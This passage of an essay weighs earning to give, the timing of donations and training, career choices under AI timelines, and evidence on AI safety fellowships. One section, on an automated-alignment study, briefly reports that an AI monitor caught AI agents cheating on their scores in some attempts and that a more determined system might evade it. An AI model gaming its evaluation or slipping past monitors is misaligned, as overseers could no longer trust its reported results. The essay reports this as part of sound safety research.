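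TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion, though some of the money may stay in donor-advised funds for a while.

Joining Anthropic now in order to donate is much less attractive. The company's donation match reportedly covers at most a quarter of a newcomer's shares, down from half, and a newcomer has missed most of the growth. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $1.5 trillion in November, and it would have to reach $6 trillion to repeat that gain. Newcomers would also give to many of the same causes as their colleagues. Spread evenly over ten years, the estimated $76 billion would provide charities with $7.6 billion a year, over four times what foundations are expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. Much of it will go to other causes, but m could still fall a lot. A job that makes dangerous AI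 arrive sooner could also do more harm than the donations do good.

Employers can also control when their staff can give. OpenAI's employees couldn't transfer their stock units without the company's approval, and in 2025 some complained that the company was preventing them from donating. According to CNBC's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*, a charity can receive up to 40% more if donors give shares directly instead of selling them and giving the cash, because the donor may avoid tax on the gain. OpenAI allowed donations that November, about 18 months late, and gave staff only a short time to decide, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Anyone planning to donate shares in a private company would benefit from checking the transfer rules before accepting the job.

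### Objections and replies

One objection to earning to give is that it can compromise a person's moral integrity. Bernard Williams's chemist, for example, would have had to betray his convictions by taking a weapons job. MacAskill replies that many people have no deep objection to the well-paid jobs open to them, and that some who do object are mistaken about what their values require. A climate campaigner might do more for the climate by joining an oil company and funding its opponents. MacAskill also cites Friedrich Engels, who worked for a firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx.

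The oil company argument holds only if someone else would have done the same harm. 80,000 Hours now takes a stricter view than MacAskill did. It says people should almost never take a harmful job in order to donate, even if they think the donations would outweigh the harm.

**Weakening commitment.** People who intend to donate may burn out in a job they dislike, or gradually adopt the habits of colleagues who keep their money. Dario Amodei is worried that AI workers are putting money before the mission, according to Fore (2026). Losing commitment can greatly reduce a person's lifetime giving. Someone who plans to give $100,000 a year for 30 years, but has a 10% chance of stopping for good after each year, will on average give less than $1 million of the planned $3 million.

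MacAskill suggests that people who earn to give make a public or even legally binding promise to donate, and spend time with people who have similar aims. 80,000 Hours says it has seen many people keep giving for years with such measures, but it does not report how many stopped. People in direct work can lose their commitment too, so a fair comparison would need dropout rates for both groups.

If most donors work in AI, charities' income will rise and fall with the price of AI shares, and the donors may avoid funding the industry's critics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that about 20% of Anthropic's shares are meant for public purposes. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $300 billion, and they would lose $150 billion if the share price halved. Employees can reduce this risk by selling some shares and diversifying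 before they give.

Donors who earn their money elsewhere offer better protection. In an Associated Press report carried by KSL, the head of a wild animal charity says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and sees a disproportionately large role for midsize donors.

Bankman-Fried, who is serving a 25-year sentence for the FTX fraud, showed how badly earning to give can go wrong. 80,000 Hours says it felt ashamed of having promoted him as an example. But it argues that the temptation to protect a fortune by dishonest means hardly affects ordinary engineers or doctors, and that politicians and heads of large organisations face similar temptations. It is unsure how much to recommend trying to become extremely rich. For people who do try, it advises strong corporate governance, advisers willing to object, and plans to let others help decide where the money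 goes.

Very rich donors also have less reason to gamble than small ones, even when they do so honestly. Suppose one donor supplies half of a field's $1 billion and stakes it all on a fair coin toss. A win raises the total to $1.5 billion, which with logarithmic returns is worth about 0.6 of a doubling. A loss cuts it to $500 million, which undoes a full doubling. The bet is therefore bad for the field on average, even though expected funding stays the same. A donor who gives $100,000 a year can take much larger risks with their own savings, because losing them would barely change the field's total funding.

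### Giving from an ordinary job

Many people have no good reason to change jobs. They may support a family, live far from any relevant employer, lack the citizenship that government work requires, or like the job they have. For someone who has applied for several kinds of direct work without success, W − R is probably close to zero, and even a modest donation does more good than another year of applications.

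A nurse who earns $80,000 and gives 10% donates $8,000 a year, or $240,000 over 30 years. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge this share and offers a trial pledge that starts at 1%. Someone who wants to give more can sometimes add paid work to a job they enjoy. For example, a teacher could tutor privately and donate the income.

Paid work can also be a better use of spare time than volunteering. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could work one extra hour and pay for 100 hours of help at $10 an hour. But if a small nonprofit needs legal advice, the lawyer's own hour may be worth more to it than a donation.

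80,000 Hours suggests judging other careers against the amount one could donate. The nurse could compare a biosecurity job with the $8,000 she already gives, plus whatever good she does in the hospital. If the new job would do more good, she can take it and keep donating, as many 80,000 Hours staff do.

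## Whether to act now or later

A nurse who gives $8,000 a year could instead invest the money and donate it all when she retires. A graduate who could join a safety nonprofit this month could first spend two years on a degree. Each would do less good now in the hope of doing more later, so much the same reasoning applies to both.

### When waiting makes a donation worth more

Suppose invested money grows at a rate r, while each dollar's usefulness falls at a rate d, mostly because other funders pay for the best projects first. Each year there is also a chance h that the catastrophe happens, the danger passes or the donor loses interest, in which case the money comes too late. After t years, a dollar set aside does e^((r − d − h)t) times as much good as a dollar given today, so waiting does more good only if r is greater than d + h.

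If a donor invests a dollar at a 7% annual return, it grows to $1.42 after five years. If the usefulness of money falls by 10% a year, each dollar then does only 61% as much good as before, and a 3% annual chance of being too late becomes a 14% chance that it can do none. On average, the donation does about 74% as much good as it would have done at the start.

If returns are logarithmic, d is the growth rate of the field's spending. AI safety funding has grown so fast that a dollar held from 2025 to 2026 probably lost about two thirds of its impact, even with interest. In nuclear risk, where a major funder left, a dollar may do more good now than it did in 2020.

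Donors can also wait to learn more. On the figures above, a donation loses about 6% of its value if delayed by a year, so waiting that long makes sense only if the donor expects to find a charity at least 6% better. A few weeks of research might be enough to find one, and very little value is lost in that time.

### When training pays off

Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that let a person contribute more later. Suppose two years of training would double someone's yearly output from one unit to two, and they have T useful years left, including the training. Working now produces T units, while training first produces 2(T − 2), so training is better only if T is more than four. The useful years may end with retirement, with a catastrophe, or when AI can do the job equally well.

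In general, t years of training that multiply yearly output by m increase total output if T, the number of years available including training, is greater than t × m ÷ (m − 1).

| Length of training | Gain in yearly output | Useful years needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 20% | 1.5 |
| Two years | 100% | 4 |
| Five years | 100% | 10 |
| Two years | 20% | 12 |

Nobody knows how many useful years they have left. If the work has no fixed end date but loses value at a rate of d + h, training that multiplies output by m and takes t years is worthwhile when ln(m) ÷ t is greater than d + h. Doubling output in two years is equivalent to a return of 35% a year, far more than the stock market's. With d + h at 13%, someone who trains first does 54% more good in total. A person can therefore sensibly donate now and still spend two years studying. But few courses double anyone's output, and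 one that adds 20% in two years is equivalent to a return of only about 9% a year, which is below the 13% needed.

### The case for patient giving

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting much longer. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* points out that $1,000 invested at 5% a year grows to over $125,000 after 100 years and about $17 million after 200.

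The case for giving later is easiest to check for cash gifts to poor people, which do less good as the recipients get richer. According to *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, the income threshold for the world's poorest tenth rose by 2.62% a year over 35 years, while shares returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over 125 years. Waiting therefore made a donation about 2.6% more useful each year, or 1.6% if the donor had a 1% yearly chance of losing the money or ceasing to care. However, recipients could invest the money themselves, as *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* also says that it has no such model for existential risk, because nobody knows how the cost of reducing the risk changes over time.

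*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later. The impatient funder can also spend faster than she otherwise would, because she knows the patient one will pay once her money runs out. A patient donor who shares a cause with impatient foundations should therefore save.

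Trammell also gives the rule for a sole funder, who should spend a fixed share of the remaining money each year, equal to (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ. In this formula, r is the rate investments earn, δ is the rate at which the funder discounts later benefits, and γ measures how quickly returns diminish. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* credits Frank Ramsey with the original result, from 1928. With logarithmic returns γ is 1, so the share is δ, whatever the investments earn.

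Even a funder who cares equally about people in every century has to include h, the annual chance that money will come too late, in their discount rate δ. If that chance is 3%, they should spend 3% of their money each year, and if it is 20%, they should spend 20%.

In Trammell's model, funders have an unlimited future, so the patient one always gets a chance to spend. If AI settles humanity's fate within ten years, money saved for after that may do no good. Patient giving is therefore much more plausible for dangers that could last for generations, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

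A delay can also become permanent, as Fortune (2026) warns. It reports that donor-advised funds in the United States hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. Trammell thinks such saving can be rational for donors who are more patient than everyone else, but that doesn't excuse donors who have just put off deciding.

### Models of spending on AI risk

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimates how quickly funders should spend if they want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive safely. Its model has one funder who controls all the money for AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns interest. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, so progress helps most in the middle of the curve and little at either end.

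The table shows what share of its money the funder should spend each year in the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer's text gives more than one figure for two of the cases.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

If safety is hard, the funder spends heavily when AGI is close because there will be no later chance. When AGI is far away, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer estimated that real funders were spending at most 3% a year, below every figure in the table.

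The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He assumed that $4 billion was available for AI risk, based on an estimate of the wealth of donors in effective altruism. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company went bankrupt within weeks. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, and it ignores research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness.

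*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a rival model in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is close. Its author says the model isn't correct. Results from models like these differ partly because the models make different assumptions about whether money left after AGI arrives has any value. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model cares only about the chance of success, so it has no reason to keep any.

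Getting the spending rate exactly right may not matter much. In Cook and Corlouer's results, the best schedule is generally only 5% to 15% better than spending whatever the investments earn. That is already fast, because they assume the money initially grows by 20% a year. A donor could easily lose more than 15% by choosing a weaker charity.

A small donor can't set the whole field's spending rate, but can move it closer to the right level. The donor should give everything now if large funders are spending too slowly, and save if they are spending too fast.

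### Giving before the new money arrives

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, the engineer who left Google to work on pandemic detection, gave a more specific reason to give sooner. Suppose other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. He can give it all now or keep half for next year. That second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9% or next year's by 1%. If returns are logarithmic, it does almost nine times as much good this year.

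He added that charities need time to grow. If a charity with a $1 million budget can at most double it each year, it can use up to $4 million two years from now. An extra $200,000 today raises that limit to $4.8 million. But if the charity can't find good staff, the extra money won't help it grow.

Kaufman warned that Anthropic might fail, that its staff might have to wait years to sell their shares, and that they might not support the causes he favours. His advice to give before they do looks good so far. The company listed its shares seven months before the June 2027 date forecast on a prediction market. The field's funding has also grown, though mostly from existing funders. Many employees' shares are locked up until spring 2027, so donors still have some time to give before them.

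The argument applies only to charities that the new donors will want to support. A group that campaigns to halt AI development may never receive Anthropic money, so its supporters have no reason to rush on that account.

There may also be too few people who can spend later donations well. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* says the field isn't ready for the billions it will receive. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* finds that nobody seems to have a concrete plan for spending that much on making AI go well. This strengthens the case for giving early to groups that train founders, managers and grantmakers. It also makes direct work more attractive, because someone who can start a good organisation in 2027 may find plenty of donors and few competitors.

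### What to do at different career stages

How quickly a person should act depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a very high level of capability. Forecasts still differ by decades. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Benjamin Todd said some of the best forecasters he knew put the chance of AI research becoming automated that year at about 10%. Anthropic's Jack Clark put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Todd plans for three scenarios, which range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He thinks not everyone has to base their plans on the earliest scenario, because a senior official has far more influence now than a new graduate.

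Suppose a student has either three or ten years left to do useful work, and spending the first two on training would double their output in each later year. Training first would reduce their total output from three units to two if they have three years, but raise it from 10 to 16 if they have ten. Training is therefore better on average unless the short scenario is more than about 86% likely. If the two scenarios are equally likely, working now is better only if a year's work matters more than six times as much in the short scenario as in the long one. That could be true if very few people are ready to help in time.

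A student can also choose training that would be useful in both cases. A master's degree with a project for a government office or a safety group produces something within months, whereas a five-year doctorate that doubles output needs ten useful years to make up for the time it takes. Todd warns students against overreacting to AI. He thinks someone who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because the gap in pay is still large and may take a long time to close. He would instead recommend office work that depends on management and social skills.

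**Mid-career professionals.** An experienced manager already has most of the skills the field needs, so a two-year degree might add only 20% to their output and would need 12 useful years to make up for the time spent. Three months of reading and introductory courses could give the same gain and make up for the time in 18 months. Todd suggests asking people at target organisations what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. He says people can move into policy, communications or operations in a couple of months. This is optimistic, given how long some experienced applicants have searched. Applying while still employed makes a slow search much less of a problem.

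**Senior officials.** An official with authority usually has little to gain from training and may lose the post by leaving to study. If the government could change in two years, the official may have even less time to act than AI forecasts suggest. 80,000 Hours says public opinion on AI hasn't yet split along clear party lines, so this may be an unusually good time to influence it. An official could use that time to set up something that will outlast their tenure, such as a reporting rule or a permanent technical team.

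Some work can't wait even if AGI is decades away. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time and matters more if AGI is further away. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are more valuable if AGI is close. Because the field needs some preparation for each case, people can choose between projects based on their skills as well as their forecasts.

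### Which skills keep their value

AI can change a career long before it ends one. Todd's example is radiology. AI reads scans well, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on images, so even instant analysis would raise their output by at most half. Employment in the field has gone up. Cash machines halved the staff each bank branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to open, and the total number of bank tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when online banking replaced branches.

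Todd expects skills to gain value if they are hard to automate fully, make AI systems more useful, or supply something society wants much more of. Many jobs in earlier sections meet at least one of these conditions. For example, a legislator's aide has to win people's trust, and an engineer who makes protective masks has to get a factory working.

Technical research is more exposed. Employers told MATS that they expect to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. They also said that senior engineers get much more from AI tools because they notice when the tools write badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later.

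In August 2026, Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested how much alignment research AI can already do itself. Alignment research aims to make AI do what people intend. The study set five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work in parallel on each of ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model, received a score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance the method closed on several public tests.

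The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison is biased in Claude's favour because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. In its summary, Anthropic contrasts the 85% of the deception gap that Claude closed with the 20% that human proposals closed on average, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

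A more worrying result for researchers is that giving Claude a human idea as a starting point made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues did this in 30 runs and let Claude choose its own direction in another 30. On problems with a reliable automatic score, skill at choosing a direction may already be worth less than employers expected when MATS interviewed them.

Human researchers would also find it hard to compete on price. Five copies running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the computers that train the models, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

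People still decided which faults to study, which tests to trust and what counted as cheating. An AI monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, but the researchers warn that a system more determined to cheat might be harder to catch. Claude also had no target where no test existed, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

These limits are most serious for the most important questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research are hard for people to check. AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This could happen even if no AI were trying to deceive anyone.

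The technical skills most likely to keep their value may therefore be designing tests for new dangers, finding mistakes in persuasive results, and judging whether the evidence justifies a release. A student who plans only to run experiments designed by others is in a much weaker position. If the value of running experiments falls by 30% a year, a student who doubles their output through two years of training will produce work worth 2 × 0.7², or 98%, of what it was worth at the start.

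Junior researchers have traditionally learned judgement by doing routine experiments, which they may now hand to AI. They can still reproduce some results themselves and look for errors in AI-written work before asking a supervisor. This is slower than accepting the output, but someone who never does it may not become the kind of senior researcher employers want.

### Hedging against a wrong forecast

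Donors can give quickly and still protect themselves. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) reports that he and his wife drew on savings to give 81% of their income in 2025, up from their usual half. He reasons that long-term savings will be mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well, so they matter mainly if the world stays fairly normal. The couple kept enough to live on in that case. If they paid off their house, they would have about $1 million in savings, which together with rent from tenants would bring in nearly $100,000 a year.

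Few people have that much protection, and copying the 81% without it would be reckless. Savings also make it easier to change careers. Someone who expects to apply for safety jobs next year may do more good by saving six months' living costs than by donating the money and having to accept the first job available.

A time limit makes a strong commitment easier to undo. In *Dan Pandori's quick takes*, one donor pledges to donate money he would otherwise save. The pledge expires in 2030 unless he renews it, and ends early if he joins a nonprofit. He can still pay into his retirement account, partly because his employer matches 50% of his contributions.

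People can keep their career options open in similar ways. A student can ask to defer a degree instead of giving up the place, and an employee can take unpaid leave for a three-month fellowship. A nurse who moves into biosecurity can keep her registration. These steps help most when someone is unsure about both the timelines and their fit for the work, because a few months in the new role will give them evidence about fit even if the forecasts don't change.

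Setting a date to review the plan and writing down forecasts to check against also helps. Kaufman does this every two years. In May 2026 he gave a 55% chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028, mostly because of AI, though he told readers not to rely on the number. A student training for a technical job might decide to stop if AI starts completing whole research projects in that field without supervision.

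When a forecast fails, people should change their plans only as much as the evidence justifies. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Clark's 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 and a sceptic's 10%. If it hasn't happened by then, their confidence in Clark's view should fall from 50% to about 31%. That may be a reason to start a longer course, but not to assume that AGI is decades away.

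## What the evidence shows about which paths have had impact

No one can check whether someone's work prevented a catastrophe, so studies of careers and donations count things that are easier to see, such as jobs, papers, laws and experts' opinions. Even an accurate count can mislead about impact if experts disagree about whether the work helps, as they do about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

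### Stronger and weaker evidence

Evidence that a programme, job or grant made a difference comes in several kinds, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. A programme draws lots among suitable applicants and later compares those who got a place with those who didn't. The two groups should otherwise be alike on average.
2. A researcher compares people who just got in with people who just missed out.
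3. An outsider checks what every participant was doing before and after, including those who would have ignored a survey.
4. Participants estimate what they would have done without the programme.
5. An organisation counts its successes or quotes grateful participants, with nothing to compare them with.

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the public claims of 17 programmes that train or place people in the field, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and the Horizon fellowship. The specialist estimated that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

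| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Measures of success that it chose before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |

Some of the most impressive numbers had the least support. BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role. LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship, reported its 90% success rate only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship reported its 70% success rate only in an appeal for donations.

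AI Safety Camp, which spends $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. MATS's Ryan Kidd replied that the camp did so because it had trouble raising money, and that better-funded programmes didn't need to. He added that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. Coefficient has never published the results, so other donors and applicants can't check them.

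Programmes can improve their reporting quickly. ML4Good, a training programme that the audit didn't cover, responded by publishing an assessment it had already written for a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good hopes to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### What happened to former fellows

MATS publishes more about its outcomes than most programs do. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78% working in the field. The true share across all those surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. It is more likely to be below 78% than above it, because people who have left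 the field probably have less reason to reply.

Only 1.4% of respondents worked on making AI more capable, which implies 35 alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job. MATS's longer-term career records later showed a ratio of 8 to 1.

The survey also asked what MATS had changed, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a very weak claim. Some individual answers are more informative. One alumnus wrote that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research group, thought that something like the group's research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

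MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 replies. According to its table, about 95% of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier AI company. At least three quarters must therefore be in both groups, so either MATS counts frontier companies as safety organisations or the data contain a mistake. Its written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to over 80%. The summary also ranks contacts and credentials above skills as the main benefit, although more respondents chose skills. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

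Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more programmes, using 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, and finds that about 80% still work in AI safety. Clay produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement about which jobs counted, and calls it directional. The profiles cover only a third to a half of alumni because he could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have moved to unrelated jobs may well leave it out.

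The dataset is more useful for showing how often programmes may be counting the same people. Of the 647 people, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and the figure was almost 30% for those from the ERA fellowship.

### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people into small research teams for a few weeks or months, now mostly online and part-time. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tries to estimate how many participants became safety researchers because of the camp. Sam Holton, who led the work, looked up the publications of 101 people from three online camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. Holton then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction.

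In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents said the camp was pivotal to their move into alignment research, and eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't respond, the share is four out of 249, or 1.6%.

Holton settled on 5% to 10%, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher, assuming a camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000. At 1.6%, the cost would be about $38,000 to $188,000.

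Checking publication records is better than relying on a survey because it includes people who would never have replied, but it can't show whether the eight would have started publishing anyway. The assessment also had conflicts of interest, since the camp's organisers commissioned it and two of Arb's directors had attended the camp. One of those directors, Gavin Leech, was among the respondents who credited the camp with their move into the field. Holton had no connection to the camp and had expected to find almost nobody whose path it had changed, which makes the positive result somewhat more credible.

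### When good selection looks like good training

The alumni of a competitive fellowship could do very well even if it helped none of them. Suppose 80 of its 100 alumni work in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so anyway. The programme can truthfully report an 80% success rate, but it has added only 20 people to the field. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated, and able enough to win a place, would often have found another way into the field.

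Replaceability can shrink the gain further. If employers could have filled 15 of those 20 jobs equally well without the programme, it may have added as few as five workers. A placement is therefore worth more in a job that attracts few qualified applicants than in a junior research post.

None of the 17 programmes has published evidence on what employers would have done instead. They could collect it by asking hiring managers who else was a finalist and whether they would have hired that person. Managers might be too generous to the person they hired, but their answers would still be more useful than another placement rate.

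Placement figures also miss some benefits. A fellowship can save employers time by identifying good candidates, help people start a year sooner, or introduce future co-founders. Kidd says MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety faster. If so, a fellow who would have entered the field anyway can still count as a success, but the benefit is a few months or a year of work rather than a whole career.

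### Comparing applicants who just missed a place

The specialist who audited the programmes proposed a better test that uses records they already have. Most programmes score their applicants and reject many who were close to getting in. Applicants just below the cutoff should be about as able as those just above it, because first impressions of junior researchers are a poor match for later ones. If many more of the people just above the cutoff work full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. Statisticians call the full version of this regression discontinuity. It fits a trend to the results on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the two trends at the cutoff.

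Researchers could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn and in published papers, without a survey. To use the scores, they would need either new consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis, because applicants gave their details for a different purpose.

Small cohorts are the main difficulty. Suppose 65% of applicants just above the cutoff enter the field, compared with 50% of those just below. A simple comparison would need about 170 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 applicants close enough on each side per cohort, that would take nine cohorts, and a regression discontinuity analysis would need more. Several programmes could combine their data, but the result would then describe fellowships in general rather than any one programme.

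MATS could start by comparing its fellows with the people on its waiting lists, which had 63 names in summer 2026. Some of these people will have joined a different fellowship, so the comparison would measure the benefit of MATS over the next-best option. This is what an applicant with several offers wants to know, but it would understate the benefit of fellowships as a whole.

In the discussion of the audit, someone with a global health background suggested a stronger test, in which MATS would select one round of fellows by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd had several objections. He thinks AI may match people at most work within a few years, so even slightly weaker fellows would waste mentors' scarce time. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and might leave if they couldn't. The most valuable results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

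These are good reasons not to use a lottery for the strongest applicants. As the specialist pointed out, they don't apply to a study of past applicants, because such a study wouldn't change who gets in. Older cohorts have also had well over 18 months to produce results. The study could test Kidd's claim about speed by comparing how long each group took to find a first job in the field. A lottery limited to applicants near the admission cutoff might be a reasonable compromise, since nobody can rank them reliably.

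Someone who has worked with ML4Good raised a more difficult objection. They said that a course for 15 people exists mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, so comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th misses most of the value. The specialist replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but less so for founding an organisation, which may depend on meeting the right person. A near-miss study can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it can't settle whether the programme should exist.

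Programmes could also run the analysis privately and publish it only if they liked the result. To prevent this, they could publish their definitions and methods first, and have the outcomes recorded by someone who doesn't know which applicants got in.

### 80,000 Hours' reviews of its own work

In its latest review, 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that it has carried out 491 candidate searches for employers since 2023. It knows of 24 hires in which its suggestions made some difference to the search, or about one for every 20 searches. This figure is more informative than a count of placements because it takes into account whom the employer would otherwise have found. The searches may be worthwhile even at that rate, since AI tools have cut the staff time for each one from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes.

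The charity also knows of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, and thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. It doesn't estimate how many of them would have seen the same advert elsewhere.

80,000 Hours' most credible finding is about its own marketing, because an organisation has little reason to invent an unflattering result. It spent $4.8 million on online adverts and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years. In 2025, an internal analysis suggested that these weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it had hoped, and it cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million. The charity also warns that keeping the review short made it more positive than it would otherwise have been.

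In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruism resource. Surveys open to anyone in the movement are a fairer test. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 37.1% of respondents named the 80,000 Hours website among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, just behind personal contacts at 38.7%. Personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were also the most common negative influences on people's involvement, probably because so many people had encountered them.

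### What drew people into the work

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 200 people on what had most increased the good they expected to do. Most of them worked on or were interested in protecting the long-term future. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whose careers its staff or advisers expected to do a lot of good.

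On one measure, organisations received about 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and local groups and online forums 10%. The university groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40% to 55% of the credit for groups. This is some evidence for running a student group, but those universities also had unusually many students who were likely to impress a funder.

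Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few projects would be over 100 times as influential as the rest. Rose reports a flatter pattern, in which the best-performing influences scored about 40 times as many points as the worst and none received more than 10% of the total. When respondents could name anything, about half of their 867 answers, including a supportive family and an open mind, had no clear connection to effective altruism.

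The survey mostly captured success stories. Respondents also knew that a major funder could see their names, which gave them a reason to speak well of organisations it supported. Open Philanthropy designed the questions with advice from leaders of some of the organisations it asked about, including 80,000 Hours.

The survey's method could also be circular, because Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents it considered more promising. OpenAI ranked highly because its employees had high weights and tended to credit their own employer. People who think OpenAI has increased the danger from AI would draw the opposite conclusion from those answers.

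### How past grants and pledges turned out

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of 23 grants totaling about $804,000, at least two years after the Long-Term Future Fund made them. Six had gone better than expected, five about as expected, three less well than hoped, and three had failed. The other six had too little public information to judge. The share that met or exceeded expectations was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on those six.

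This success rate may be good for a fund that takes risks, since one excellent project can make up for several failures. But Sempere judged each grant against his own expectations after a brief online search, and he didn't look at rejected applicants. He also excluded five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. People who had already done the kind of work they proposed did noticeably better, which supports the advice to start with a small project.

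A grant's measurable result can be far from its real aim, as with the grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He received $39,000, and his average audience rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 views per video. Sempere estimated the cost at no more than about 30 cents a view but couldn't tell how many viewers became researchers or donors.

Donors can't use this record to choose a fund today, because the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* says its managers were stepping back and believed donors had trusted them personally. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* lists a new Transformative AI Fund with similar aims, but the organization hasn't evaluated it. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight possible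 evaluators of such charities and funds but couldn't complete as many reviews as it wanted.

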